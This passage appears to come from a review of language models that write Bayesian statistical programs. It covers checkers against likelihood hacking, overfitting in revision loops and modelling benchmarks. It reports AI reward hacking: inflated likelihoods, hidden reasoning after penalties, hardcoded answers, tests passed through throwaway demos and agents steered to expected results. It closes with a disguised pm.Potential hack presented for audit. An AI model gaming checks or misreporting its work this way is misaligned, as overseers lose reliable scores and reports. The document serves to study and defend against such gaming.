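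Σ Σ q(y₁) q(y₂ | y₁) = Σ q(y₁) × 1 = 1

The inner sum is one for every value of y₁ because q(y₂ | y₁) is a proper distribution. If the program has an unknown parameter, the total is one for each value of the parameter, and averaging over the prior leaves it at one. If the program chooses between two branches, its total is a weighted average of the branches' totals, which are both one, so it is also one. The language has no other constructions, so the result holds for all its programs.

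The theorem applies to an idealised language with exact real numbers and no recursion, so it does not rule out numerical overflow. It also does not cover the algorithm that estimates the marginal likelihood. Karwowski and colleagues warn that errors in such algorithms could give a language model something new to exploit.

### An honest score for a wrong model

To see what the theorem secures, divide a program's reported likelihoods by their total M. This gives a proper distribution, q. The program's expected log score on new data is then

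constant − KL(true process, q) + log M

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the constant is the same for every program. A program can therefore raise its expected score either by describing the process better or by increasing M. Under the three rules, log M is always zero, so a program can raise its expected score only by describing the process better.

This makes the score valid, but a model with a valid score can still be wrong. The Poisson and negative binomial models of the help desk both satisfy all three rules. If the negative binomial is the true process, it will score higher, but only if someone or something proposes it. Otherwise the Poisson model may win with a valid score and still badly understate the chance of overload.

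The formula also applies only to new data. Suppose the language model sees the three flips, heads, tails and heads, before it writes the program. It could then write a program that gives this sequence a probability of 1 and the other seven a probability of 0. The probabilities sum to 1, the program breaks no rule, and its log score of 0 is the highest possible. This kind of overfitting can also arise when a fixed language model revises a program repeatedly. Detecting it requires data that the language model has not seen.

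Someone also has to tell the checker which columns are outcomes, because the rules let the program use the other columns in any way. If one of those columns is a copy of the outcome, the program can use it to predict the outcome perfectly. In the theorem, the copy stays fixed while the probabilities of the possible outcomes are summed, so the total is still one.

### Checking programs during training

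Karwowski and colleagues built two checkers that approximate the safe language. SafePyMC inspects a PyMC program before fitting and rejects it if it contains a `pm.Potential` term or an unrestricted custom distribution, or if it fails to connect its observations to the supplied data. It rejected all 20 high-scoring hacks and accepted the one honest program tested. All the hacks used `pm.Potential`, so banning that term alone would have produced the same result. Testing a single honest program also gives almost no information about how often SafePyMC wrongly rejects honest programs.

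In a larger test, SafePyMC checked 37,339 working programs and rejected all 116 that had positive rewards. Karwowski and colleagues audited 108 of these numerically, found evidence of likelihood hacking in 86, and reached no conclusion about the other 22. SafePyMC can never be complete, because Python programs can alter their own objects while running.

SafeStan offers a stronger guarantee. It checks Stan code before the program runs, and Stan's stricter syntax makes the rules harder to evade. Any program that passes should have a total of one. In a trial of 12 training steps, software translated 4,800 PyMC programs into Stan and discarded the 5.2% that failed to translate. A search for suspicious patterns flagged seven of the remaining programs. SafeStan caught one more, which had used the data to choose between two branches before observing the data.

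In another trial, the language model GPT-5.2 acted as a judge and read 9,600 programs over 12 steps. It flagged five as hacks, and each received a reward of −100. One of the five had an added term too small for the numerical check to detect. But the judge's verdicts come with no proof, and training against a judge has risks. Rogero describes experiments in which developers penalised AI systems for reasoning that revealed reward hacking, and the systems learned to obscure the reasoning while they continued to hack. It is an open question whether the same would happen with a judge that reads code, but the misleading labels show that a hack can look like standard practice.

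No program failed the numerical check in the three runs with safeguards (0 of 420 with the judge and 0 of 218 with SafeStan). At the 1.1% failure rate of the runs without safeguards, about seven of these 638 programs would have failed. The safeguards therefore probably worked, though 218 programs are too few to say much about SafeStan alone. Karwowski and colleagues report that neither safeguard impaired training.

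### What the rules exclude

SafeStan bans some constructions that honest statisticians use. To measure how much this restricts them, Karwowski and colleagues collected 1,163 published Stan models and had a language model try to translate each into SafeStan. They then ran the original and translated versions to confirm that the results matched.

| Result | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Compatible as written | 315 | 27% |
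| Compatible after minor changes | 406 | 35% |
| Needs major changes | 442 | 38% |

The overall figure of 62% depends on the mix of sources. One author's case studies supplied 302 of the models, and 88% of those were compatible, compared with 53% of the rest. The figure for posteriordb, the public collection from which Li and colleagues took their experts' programs, is 49%.

Some of the minor changes may also weaken the guarantee. The instructions to the translating language model included an example that added an unprotected copy of the outcome, so that the program could use it before the observation. The copy is harmless there, because the program only computes an average from it and never uses that average. But a proposer with access to such a copy could predict the outcome from it. During training, the evaluator can prevent this by fixing the inputs in advance.

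The most common obstacle, found in 164 models, was a flat or improper prior, meaning one whose total probability is infinite. Excluding these models matters little here, because a model with an improper prior has no valid marginal likelihood, and its author can usually substitute a very wide proper prior. Another 40 models mixed several distributions, which Stan has no built-in command for. The safe language allows mixtures, so SafeStan could add a command for them. Karwowski and colleagues estimate that these two changes would raise the compatible share to 79.5%.

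The missing command matters in the help desk example. If fifteen of the fifty hours had no calls, an analyst might suspect that the phone line was sometimes down, and mix a distribution that always gives zero with a Poisson or negative binomial one. Stan users normally write such a mixture by adding terms to the score, which SafeStan rejects. Until SafeStan has a mixture command, a proposer restricted to it could not easily express what may be the right explanation. Other excluded models would be harder to support, including many that track hidden states over time or estimate the size of an animal population from repeated captures.

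## What happens when a loop revises until its checks pass?

Training can turn a check into a target, and so can a loop with a fixed language model if it revises a program until the checks pass, or tries many programs and keeps the best. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. In Box's loop, once a check has been used to select a model, passing it is no longer independent evidence about that model.

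A wrong model can pass by chance when the loop makes many attempts. It can also pass because the loop overfitted a test set it used repeatedly, or because a revision hid the fault from the check instead of fixing it.

### Luck over many attempts

Suppose a check fails 90% of wrong models. If a loop never finds the right model but makes 20 independent attempts, the probability that at least one of them passes is

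1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88

After a long search, a pass is therefore much weaker evidence that the model is sound. Suppose half of all loops produce a sound model, which always passes, and the other half produce only wrong ones. If each loop makes one attempt, a model that passes has a 91% probability of being sound. With up to 20 attempts, the probability is 53%, barely above the 50% before the check. Real revisions resemble one another, so the chance that a wrong model passes within 20 attempts is usually lower than the 88% for independent attempts. With three attempts, the limit in Xu and colleagues' repair experiments, that chance would be 27% even if the attempts were independent.

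Keeping the best score has a similar effect. McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, estimate how far the best of K equally good models will appear to be ahead:

lead ≈ σ Φ⁻¹((K − 0.5) / K)

Here σ is the standard error of each score and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For 20 models the formula gives 1.96 standard errors, slightly above the exact value of 1.87. The exact value rises to 2.5 for 100 models and 3.2 for 1,000. These figures assume independent errors. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, as they might when the models are similar, the lead is half as large.

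A candidate with a misleading score can still be a good choice. In one of McLatchie and Vehtari's simulations, with up to 100 candidates, the selected candidate predicted new data almost as well as the best one, even though its score was much too high. They propose estimating this bias from the spread of the candidates' scores, a calculation that takes seconds or minutes. They also warn that the bias can build up when a search makes one selection after another, as Box's loop does.

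### Overfitting a test set

The loop overfits when it uses test set results to decide what to try next, because the model gradually fits the quirks of that set. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses random data to show that this takes little feedback.

They generated 10,000 input variables and a yes-or-no label unrelated to any of them. A simulated analyst kept the variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both the training set and the test set, by at least one standard error each time. About 500 variables meet this condition by chance. In the test set their average correlation is about 1.5 standard errors, or 0.015 with 10,000 observations. The analyst then combined 500 variables into one classifier, and the small correlations added up:

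accuracy on the test set ≈ Φ(500 × 0.015 / √500) = Φ(0.34) = 63%

The experiment did give a test accuracy of about 63%. On new data, the accuracy was 50%.

AI agents can do the same. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for a way to predict an AI system's score on a 107-task benchmark from its results on 32 of the tasks. The agent tried 34 methods, and the error on the six systems that guided the search fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh system, which the agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

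Reusing a test set does not always do this much damage. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had agents improve machine-learning models on eight tasks, for up to several hundred iterations. They found no overfitting when the agents saw only the validation score. They think this is because good strategies are simple, since a second agent could usually match the result from a description of 32 tokens (words or parts of words), which has little room for the quirks of a dataset. But when they gave agents the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs, 38 of 102 saved models did over 10% better on the validation data than on held-out data.

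This is good evidence that overfitting is avoidable, but their validation sets had at least 5,000 observations. BoxLM's four expert comparisons used datasets of 8 to 40 observations.

### Silencing the check

Suppose the help desk's phone line is down a third of the time, and calls otherwise arrive at a constant rate of six an hour. The counts still have a mean of 4 and a variance of 12, but about 17 of the fifty hours have no calls. The negative binomial model with φ = 2 therefore fails a check on the number of hours without calls.

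The right repair is a mixture that allows for a dead line. But a loop could pass the check by using a narrow prior to force φ down to 0.6. The model then predicts about fifteen hours without calls, and its variance rises from 12 to about 31. The held-out log score would not prevent this, because the widened model scores about 0.05 per count better than the one it replaces, although both score roughly 0.4 worse than the mixture. The widened model also overestimates the chance of more than ten calls in an hour, at 11% instead of about 3%, so the help desk might hire staff when it should repair the line. A check of the busiest hour would probably expose the fault, because the widened model predicts a maximum above 20 and the real maximum would be around 11.

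Coding agents do something similar with software tests. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents had to build a software library. Without access to the final test, they wrote real but incomplete libraries. When they could run the test as they worked, they got nearly perfect scores but put the tested behaviour into a throwaway demo and left the library unused or missing.

Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, scored agents on how well their code matched speech transcripts to verses of the Quran, using recordings the agents could see. In each of three runs, OpenAI's Codex wrote between 19 and 41 verse numbers directly into its code, while Claude Code wrote none. The researchers then added a hidden test set, told the agents about it, removed the correct answers from the error reports and isolated the runs from each other. Codex stopped hardcoding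 verse numbers, though the experiment can't show which change was responsible. Codex's matching method also did better than Claude's on the hidden data, contrary to the researchers' prediction, so a gamed score can hide a good method as well as a bad one.

### AutoStan's gains and warning signs

Dürr's AutoStan, from March 2026, revises Stan programs against a fixed test set and has no separate critic. A coding agent, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, receives a short description of the data and 56 lines of general instructions. It then repeats three steps:

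1. It reads the training data and the log of earlier attempts, and writes or edits a Stan program.
2. It runs a script that fits the program and returns the sampler diagnostics and the held-out log score on the test set.
3. It keeps the change or reverts it.

The agent stops after three attempts in a row without improvement, or after 20 in total. File permissions prevent it from reading the test data or the script. The scores below have their sign reversed, so lower is better. The last column gives the score of the process that generated the data.

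| Dataset | Test observations | First program | Best program | True process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve with outliers, large | 200 | 2.159 | 1.226 | 1.144 |
| Curve with outliers, small | 30 | 2.248 | 1.124 | 0.944 |
| Group averages, small | 40 | 1.500 | 1.500 | 1.494 |
| Group averages, large | 200 | 1.404 | 1.401 | 1.404 |
| A different slope for each group | 75 | 1.818 | 1.274 | 1.263 |
| German football results | 99 | 1.566 | 1.543 | unknown |

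The gain on the large outlier dataset is real. Dürr had moved about 6% of the training observations by 10 to 15 units. The first program, a straight line with normal errors, accommodated them by making all its predictions very wide. The agent's first revision used a curve and a distribution with heavier tails, which improved the score from 2.16 to 1.32. Later it added a separate component for outliers and reached 1.23. The final program gave a typical test observation about 2.5 times the probability density that the first did, a larger gain than picking the luckiest of 15 equally good programs could produce.

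The smaller gains are less trustworthy. On the large dataset of group averages, the best program scored 1.4014, slightly better than the true process at 1.4039. No model can beat the true process on average over new data, so the difference must be luck or overfitting. Dürr calls it mild overfitting to the test set.

On the dataset with different slopes, the agent found the right structure in its first revision, which scored 1.309. It then improved the score by 0.035, almost entirely by adding features that the true process lacks, including heavier tails, curves and finally a bend in each group's line. These additions closed three quarters of the remaining gap to the true process's score, so someone who saw only the scores would think the agent was getting closer to the truth. The bend improved the score by 0.010 per observation, which makes the 75 test observations together only about twice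 as probable. AutoStan's instructions set no minimum size for an improvement.

The agent also dealt with one warning by removing a source of uncertainty. When it tried to estimate the spread of the outliers, R-hat rose to 1.52 because the sampler kept confusing the outliers with the ordinary data. The agent went back to fixing the spread at 10, a value it had chosen by looking at the data. This restored good sampling and improved the score, but the posterior no longer includes any uncertainty about the spread. Requiring the outliers to have a larger spread than the ordinary data might have solved the problem while still allowing the agent to estimate the outliers' spread.

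AutoStan's scoring script has another weakness. It takes the likelihoods from a list called `log_lik`, which the agent's own program fills in. The program needs the test outcomes to compute this list, so it could "predict" each outcome with a normal distribution centred on that outcome. With a standard deviation of 0.001, the score would be −5.99, far better than the true process would score.

Dürr writes that the score "cannot be gamed by over-or under-confident predictions". This is true only if the reported likelihoods come from a proper probability distribution that does not depend on the outcome. He normalises the densities of a rival method, TabPFN, but does not discuss whether the agent's programs might misreport theirs. None of his scores suggests that they did. But since training can teach a language model to inflate likelihoods, the script should test for inflated values, for example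 by supplying made-up outcomes and checking that the reported densities integrate to one.

### Agents that reach the result someone expects

An analyst may also prefer a particular answer, and a loop gives many chances to reach it. Several recent studies gave AI agents the same data and compared their conclusions.

Agents disagree even when nobody steers them. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) reports that running a language model repeatedly with identical settings can give different results. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 Claude Code agents test six hypotheses on the same stock market data. On some questions, most of the disagreement came from a single choice, such as whether to measure trading volume in dollars or in shares, which explained 95% of the variance in the agents' estimates of its trend. Written reviews by other AI agents barely reduced the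 disagreement. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports reduced it sharply, but largely because they copied those reports, so their agreement was not independent confirmation.

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) tested whether instructions can steer an agent's conclusions. They ran 4,946 analyses with four language models on three datasets, giving each agent one of five sets of instructions. Agents told to search aggressively for support declared the hypothesis supported 34 to 66 percentage points more often than agents told it was implausible. An AI auditor rejected 57% of the aggressive searches and 23% of the neutral analyses, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. Merely describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made only a modest difference.

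Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that stating a belief in an agent's prompt could be enough to change the result it reported. They told each agent to analyse the data rigorously, but also gave it a short paragraph of opinion, such as that immigration weakens support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, saw the results between rounds, and then chose one model to report. Agents with opposing beliefs obtained nearly identical results in the first round. The gap between them grew over the following rounds, and grew again when they chose what to report. On the immigration question, it reached 72% of the gap between human research teams with opposing views. A smaller gap appeared even when the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real relationship.

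The requirement to fit 100 models and report one may explain why beliefs mattered more here than in the study by Bertran, Fogliato and Wu. It also makes this experiment the closest to Box's loop. The individual analyses looked sound to most reviewers. An AI reviewer passed 86% of them, and in a sample of 40, 78% were passed by a majority of human experts.

An agent that resists a blunt request for a particular result may still give in when the request is reworded. *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026) describes a test in which two coding agents analysed four published datasets with null results. Their estimates stayed stable when the prompt openly asked for significant results, but changed when it presented the same request as a way to put bounds on uncertainty.

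### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is a final test set that the loop never touches and the analyst uses only once. AutoStan has none, so its published scores are the same ones that guided its search. But a final test set can take a lot of data. Suppose the difference in log score between two programs varies across observations with a standard deviation of 0.2. Confirming a gain of 0.01, about the gain from the bend, at two standard errors would then take 1,600 new observations. And if the analyst revises the model after a bad result, the test set is no longer untouched.

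Another remedy is to limit what the loop can learn from each use of the test set. In the algorithm that Dwork and colleagues call Thresholdout, the analyst can use the training set freely but can query the test set only through software:

1. The software compares a model's average result on the training set with its average on the test set.
2. If the two are close, it returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing about the test set.
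3. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the test result with some noise added and deducts one from a budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

This prevented the overfitting in the random-data experiment, but the formal guarantee needs far more data than most Bayesian analyses have. The theorem requires over a million test observations, even with the smallest budget, to measure the accuracy of 20 classifiers to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues do not intend the constants in the proof for direct use, and the method worked with 10,000 observations in their experiment.

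Answering only yes or no is cheaper. If a loop could end with any of M models, measuring them all to within τ, with a failure probability of δ, takes

n = ln(2M/δ) / (2τ²)

observations. For 20 models fixed in advance, with the same accuracy and confidence as above, n is about 330. If the loop chooses each model after seeing the previous answers, 20 yes-or-no answers can lead to at most 2²⁰ models, about a million, and n rises only to about 880. Bertran, Roth and Wu tried this by telling agents only whether each model had improved on the best so far. The agents did at least as well on held-out data as agents that saw full scores, on all eight tasks. AutoStan could make the same change easily.

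Both guarantees apply to results between 0 and 1, such as accuracy. A log score has no lower limit, so one very surprising observation can outweigh all the others. Dwork and colleagues' second algorithm, SparseValidate, accepts any yes-or-no question, including whether a log score beats a threshold. But its guarantee depends on how often a program chosen in advance would get a "yes" by chance, and someone has to work out that rate.

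Analysts can avoid the problem by collecting new data after settling on the model, as Prystawski and colleagues did. When new data are unavailable, researchers sometimes preregister, which means publishing an analysis plan before seeing any results. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that this fails when a language model is part of the analysis, because anyone can run the analysis privately before registering it. The paper proposes registering a plan for a language model that does not exist yet. That would help when the language model produces the data, for example by labelling texts, but less when it writes a program to fit data the analyst already has.

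The easiest remedy is to log every revision, as AutoStan does. A log records how many attempts the loop made and how much their scores varied, both of which McLatchie and Vehtari's correction requires, but it does not correct a score by itself. Miao and colleagues use logs to measure how unusual a reported result is. They collect thousands of analyses by agents with different beliefs and discard those that fail review. Their measure, the m-value, is the share of the remaining results that are at least as extreme as the reported one, doubled to allow for both directions. Of the human teams' results on immigration, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if the teams had picked analyses at random from the agents' collection. Building the collection cost about $100.

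Gao and Xiao instead have one agent list the reasonable choices in a published study and another reject invalid ones before anyone sees an estimate. Software then runs every remaining combination. Across ten published studies, the share of valid combinations that kept the direction and statistical significance of a main conclusion ranged from 0% to 78%.

Both methods depend on which analyses the agents think of, and a summary of the log can leave out the choice that mattered. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that about a third of 1,120 items recovered from AI agents' analyses did not fit a fixed list of categories, and in one example a choice outside the list changed the conclusion. Keeping the full code of every attempt, as Askarbekuly and colleagues did, is therefore safer.

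## How well do AI agents do on scientific modelling benchmarks?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A scientific modelling benchmark should measure at least four abilities: predicting new data, choosing informative experiments, finding the right structure, and explaining the result so that someone else can use it. An agent can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, the polynomial that GPT-4V fitted to the falcon counts filled gaps in the record well, but it does not explain why the population crashed. Most of the similar benchmarks listed in *WhatWorkedBench* (2026) score only one or two kinds of result, such as a numerical answer or a recovered equation.

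### Ten simulated worlds

*BoxingGym* tests prediction, choice of experiments and explanation. Gandhi and colleagues built it from ten simulated worlds, most of them PyMC programs whose parameters the agent cannot see. In the dugong world, for example, the agent picks an age and receives the length of a dugong of that age. It can run up to ten experiments, choosing each after seeing the earlier results.

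The score for prediction compares the agent with a constant guess, which is the average outcome over random experiments and parameter values:

standardised error = (agent's error − error of the constant guess) / spread of outcomes

Zero means that the agent did no better than the constant guess, and a negative score means that it did better.

In the explanation test, the agent writes a length-limited account of its findings after its ten experiments. A novice, always GPT-4o, then makes predictions from the account alone. The test works for any kind of theory because the agent can express its findings in ordinary language.

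### Expected information gain

The score for choosing experiments uses expected information gain, the amount by which an experiment should reduce uncertainty about the parameters θ. For an experiment d with possible outcomes y, it is

EIG(d) = average over y of [H(θ) − H(θ | y, d)]

H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is.

In a simplified version of the world in which an infection spreads, each person has caught it by time t with probability 1 − e^(−θt). The rate θ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2, so there is one bit of uncertainty about it. Checking one person at t = 1 resolves 0.18 bits on average. Checking at t = 0.01 or t = 10 resolves less than 0.004 bits, because under either rate almost nobody has caught the infection at the earlier time and almost everybody has at the later one.

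Most worlds have no exact formula for the gain, so the software estimates it by simulation:

1. Draw a parameter value from the prior and simulate the outcome of the experiment.
2. Divide the probability of that outcome under the drawn value by its average probability under many other values from the prior.
3. Repeat many times and average the logarithm of this ratio.

The agent's regret is the difference between the gain of its chosen experiment and the largest gain among 100 random ones. GPT-4o had the lowest regret of the six language models tested. Qwen2.5-32B predicted well in some worlds despite choosing less informative experiments, so good prediction did not always require low regret.

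This measure treats the structure of the world as known. It gives credit for narrowing down the parameters of the true program, but an agent that doesn't yet know the form of that program may sensibly choose an experiment to tell two forms apart. Yuh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models*, use a version that counts both kinds of information:

I(y; m, θ) = I(y; m) + I(y; θ | m)

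The first term on the right is the expected information about which form m is correct, and the second is the expected information about the parameters within each form.

### Why writing programs did not help GPT-4o

Gandhi and colleagues compared plain GPT-4o with Box's Apprentice, a version that also writes a PyMC program, fits it and uses the result. The table gives standardised errors (lower is better) when the prompt described the subject.

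| World | GPT-4o, no experiments | GPT-4o, ten experiments | Apprentice, ten experiments | Novice, told by GPT-4o | Novice, told by Apprentice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices between money now and later | 0.32 | 0.87 | 1.17 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Signals from hidden sources | 0.30 | 0.59 | 1.45 | 4.75 | 1.18 |
| Spread of an infection | 0.54 | −1.06 | −1.02 | −1.08 | 0.58 |
| Students' answers to test questions | 0.12 | −0.24 | −0.12 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
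| Dugong growth | −0.04 | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.06 | −0.09 |
| Falcon population | 1.95 | −0.57 | 0.04 | −0.65 | 0.97 |
| Survival after mastectomy | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Predators and prey | 0.38 | −0.31 | – | −0.01 | – |
| Emotions after a gamble | 1.04 | 1.22 | – | 0.90 | – |
| Moral dilemmas | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

The Apprentice has no scores for two worlds because GPT-4o could not reliably write working programs for them. In the other eight, plain GPT-4o predicted better than the Apprentice in seven and equally well in one. The Apprentice's explanations helped the novice predict better in six of the eight. Most of these gaps are small compared with the variation between the five runs. The results show that adding a statistical program brought no reliable benefit, but they don't establish that it hurt prediction or helped explanation.

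Gandhi and colleagues found that the Apprentice tended to choose forms that were too simple, such as a straight line for a curved relationship, because it had so little data. It also had few chances to recover from a bad choice. It wrote one program for the explanations, after the tenth experiment, and three over the whole run when choosing experiments. BoxLM wrote 24 programs in its main experiment and kept those with the best held-out scores.

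More data did not always lower plain GPT-4o's error, which was higher after ten experiments than before the first in four of the ten worlds. Background knowledge did not always help either. Of the eight worlds where the description of the subject could be removed, removing it lowered GPT-4o's final error in three and raised it in four. Some language models assumed from the description that the signals were symmetric around the origin, and kept that assumption when the data contradicted it.

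### What newer systems score on BoxingGym

Murphy compared the Model Discovery Agent with his own reimplementation of Box's Apprentice on seven of the ten worlds. Both used Claude Opus 4.7 with its reasoning mode off. He left out the emotion and moral dilemma worlds because a language model plays the participants, so an agent would partly be studying another language model's preferences. He gave no reason for also leaving out the predator–prey world.

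The Model Discovery Agent's error was orders of magnitude lower than the Apprentice's on the infection world, and it was also lower on the falcon and dugong worlds. The two tied on the choices about money, which both predicted almost perfectly, and nearly tied on survival. GPT-4o had done worse than a constant guess on both the money and survival worlds. Without writing any program, Opus 4.7 also predicted infections and falcons better than the Apprentice did, which fits the earlier finding that a program is not enough by itself.

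Neither system had an advantage on the last two worlds, the test questions and the hidden sources. The test-question world has only six students and six questions, and the agents saw eight of the 36 answers. Both agents' predictions had a mean squared error of about 0.27, worse than the 0.22 or so from always predicting the overall rate of correct answers. Their errors also grew as they collected more answers. On the hidden sources, choosing experiments by information gain was no better than choosing at random. Murphy did not report the novice test because its results varied too much.

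Yuh and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 with a system that, like Murphy's, has the language model propose forms and software fit and weigh them. They ran it on five worlds, leaving out the same three as Murphy. They also left out the test questions and hidden sources, and removed the variable names and task descriptions. After two initial observations and 30 experiments, their system had a lower average error than the Apprentice, LLM-AutoSciLab or direct prediction by Opus 5.5. The comparison is uneven because the averages cover only 10 of the Apprentice's 15 runs and 8 of LLM-AutoSciLab's. Most of the missing runs crashed or produced no usable predictions.

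A separate experiment by Yuh and colleagues helps explain the Apprentice's poor results. For each of 27 BoxingGym runs, they collected 20 random observations and listed 12 candidate forms, one of which was correct. They then varied who chose the form and who set its parameters. The errors below are relative to direct prediction.

| Form chosen by | Parameters set by | Relative error | Correct form chosen |
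|---|---|---|---|
| (direct prediction) | – | 1.00 | – |
| Language model | language model | 0.87 | 5 of 27 |
| Language model | software | 1.39 | 5 of 27 |
| Marginal likelihood | software | 0.67 | 17 of 27 |

Opus 5.5 usually chose a wrong form even though the right one was on the list. Fitting its choice properly then made the predictions worse than using no program. The Apprentice, which fitted whatever single program GPT-4o wrote, could have had the same problem. On NewtonBench, a benchmark of altered physical laws, however, the language model chose the correct form in 63 of 70 runs, compared with 55 when software chose by marginal likelihood.

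The method of choosing experiments also affected the error. In runs with an earlier version of the system, the final error on the five worlds was 0.010 when the system chose experiments by the combined information gain and 0.057 when it chose them at random.

*Unsatz* (2026) compared nine agents on 80 simulated worlds from 20 domains, giving them no hint about the form of the law governing each world. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 worlds and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, while none of the other seven solved more than 24. DeepSeek and Kimi used nearly as much of their budgets as GPT-6 Astra but solved about a third as many worlds, so a larger budget does not explain the lead. Success on a given world was partly luck. When the researchers repeated some of the runs, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 got the same outcome on 78% of those worlds.

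### Benchmarks built on real data

Simulated worlds have known answers, but benchmark designers who use real data have to decide what counts as a right answer, usually by taking one from a published paper.

DiscoveryBench gives an agent a dataset and a goal, and asks for a hypothesis that the data support. A language model then compares this hypothesis with the reference answer on the context in which it holds, the variables involved and the relationship between them. For example, an agent might correctly report that income and school attendance rise together but miss that this is true only in rural areas. In *Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported average scores of 13.2% for GPT-4o, 26.9% for GPT-5 Mini and 35.2% for SciDisco-14B, a small language model they trained for this kind of work. They did not test the leading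 models of late 2026, which would probably score higher.

*ScienceAgentBench* tests whether agents can write programs for steps in published research. Nine experts checked its 102 tasks, which come from 44 papers. In the first results, from 2024, the best agent solved 32.4% of the tasks, or 34.3% with advice from experts. The best *ScienceAgentBench* score on Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* is similar, at 33.3% for OpenAI's o3. However, the leaderboard has paused adding new models, and the newest in this ranking date from August 2025.

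The score of 33.3% is therefore weak evidence about current agents. It also depends on the scaffold, the software that lets a language model run code and read the results. The same leaderboard also lists o3 with another scaffold, at 9.8%. On CORE-Bench, which the leaderboard also hosts, researchers at Princeton University found that switching Claude Opus 4.5 to a scaffold based on Claude Code greatly raised its score. After correcting some grading errors by hand, the team declared CORE-Bench solved.

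Newer benchmarks better show what agents can do now. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* has 70 tasks that researchers took from their own work. GPT-6 Astra completes 68.1% of them and Claude Opus 5.5 completes 63.3%. These scores have risen quickly. When Terminal-Bench announced the benchmark, the best result in the mathematical sciences was 33.3%, and the second-best in engineering was 14.8%.

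FrontisAI's *NatureBench* compares coding agents with human researchers' published results on 90 machine-learning tasks from papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Agents get four hours per task and no web search. The best agent matched or beat the published result on 47.8% of the tasks, and the most that any agent beat by more than 10% was 17.8%. The original researchers had no four-hour limit, but they also had no earlier result to aim for.

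### What the scores can hide

Many of BoxingGym's worlds come from textbooks, so an agent may recall the right program instead of discovering it. In Murphy's test, the language model's proposals for the test-question world included the standard formula that had generated the data, under its textbook name. The eight answers it was given could not have singled out that formula. The dugong and falcon worlds come from the same public collection that Li and colleagues used to test BoxLM. Removing the labels, as Yuh and colleagues did, makes recall harder, but a language model can still try familiar curves. NewtonBench goes further by changing the laws, so the textbook version is wrong.

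Using a language model as the grader adds another source of error, because BoxingGym's novice test depends on what GPT-4o already knows and how well it follows an explanation. The benchmark's results table allows a rough check, since its first column scores GPT-4o's guesses before any experiments. With GPT-4o's explanations, the novice did better than those guesses in five worlds, equally well in one and worse in four. In the dugong world, its error improved only from −0.04 to −0.06, so the explanation added little to what GPT-4o could already guess.

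DiscoveryBench's scores also depend on which language model judges the answers, and may partly reflect whether a hypothesis is stated in the expected form. Xu, Zhang and colleagues found that the ranking changed on DABStep, a benchmark of business data analysis with definite answers. SciDisco-14B scored highest on DiscoveryBench, easily beating Claude Sonnet 4, but got only 9.3% of DABStep's hard tasks right, compared with 19.8% for Claude Sonnet 4. The two benchmarks also set different kinds of task, so the judge may not fully explain the change in ranking.

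Competent analysts often disagree about which variables to include or how to measure them, so an agent scored against a single reference answer can also lose marks for a defensible choice. To avoid this, BLADE (Gu et al., 2024) collected independent analyses of each research question from several experts, and an agent can get credit for any approach those experts considered reasonable. It can still lose marks for an approach that none of them thought of.

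The most serious weakness for scientific modelling is that agents can predict well without finding the right mechanism. *EurekaBench* (2026) scores prediction and scientific insight separately. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both reached a predictive accuracy of 47.4%, almost level with the 48.8% of human solutions, but Fable 5.1 scored 42.4% for scientific insight and Astra 29.4%. Their overall scores were 29.8% and 28.7%, compared with 63.7% for the mechanisms that people had found. *EurekaBench* also reports that agents treated the search for a mechanism as a score to optimise.

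How much a system outperforms direct prediction by a language model can depend on what the benchmark scores. Yuh and colleagues ran early tests on nine simulated enzyme reactions, in which the measured speed was the product of a basic law and the effects of temperature and acidity. Their system predicted the measured speeds better than the language model on all nine reactions, and its error was about 1/87 as large. When they compared the same predictions with the basic law alone, the system's error was only 28% lower, and each method was the most accurate on four of the nine reactions.

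## Can people audit a model that an AI has built?

A system's average benchmark score is only weak evidence about any one program it writes. Someone who wants to rely on a program can also audit it by examining the program and how the system produced it. An auditor can check whether the code does what its description claims, whether the program's assumptions are plausible, and whether the system gathered the evidence for it fairly. A program can pass some of these checks and fail others.

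### An audit of five lines

Return to the help desk whose phone line is down a third of the time. Suppose that a language model produces this program after several revisions:

```
with pm.Model():
    rate = pm.Gamma("rate", mu=4, sigma=0.5)
    phi = pm.Exponential("phi", lam=0.5)
    pm.NegativeBinomial("calls", mu=rate, alpha=phi, observed=counts)
    pm.Potential("regularisation", -50 * (phi - 0.6)**2)
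```

According to the accompanying description, the call rate varies from hour to hour, the model allows for hours when the line is down, and the priors are weakly informative (they rule out only absurd values).

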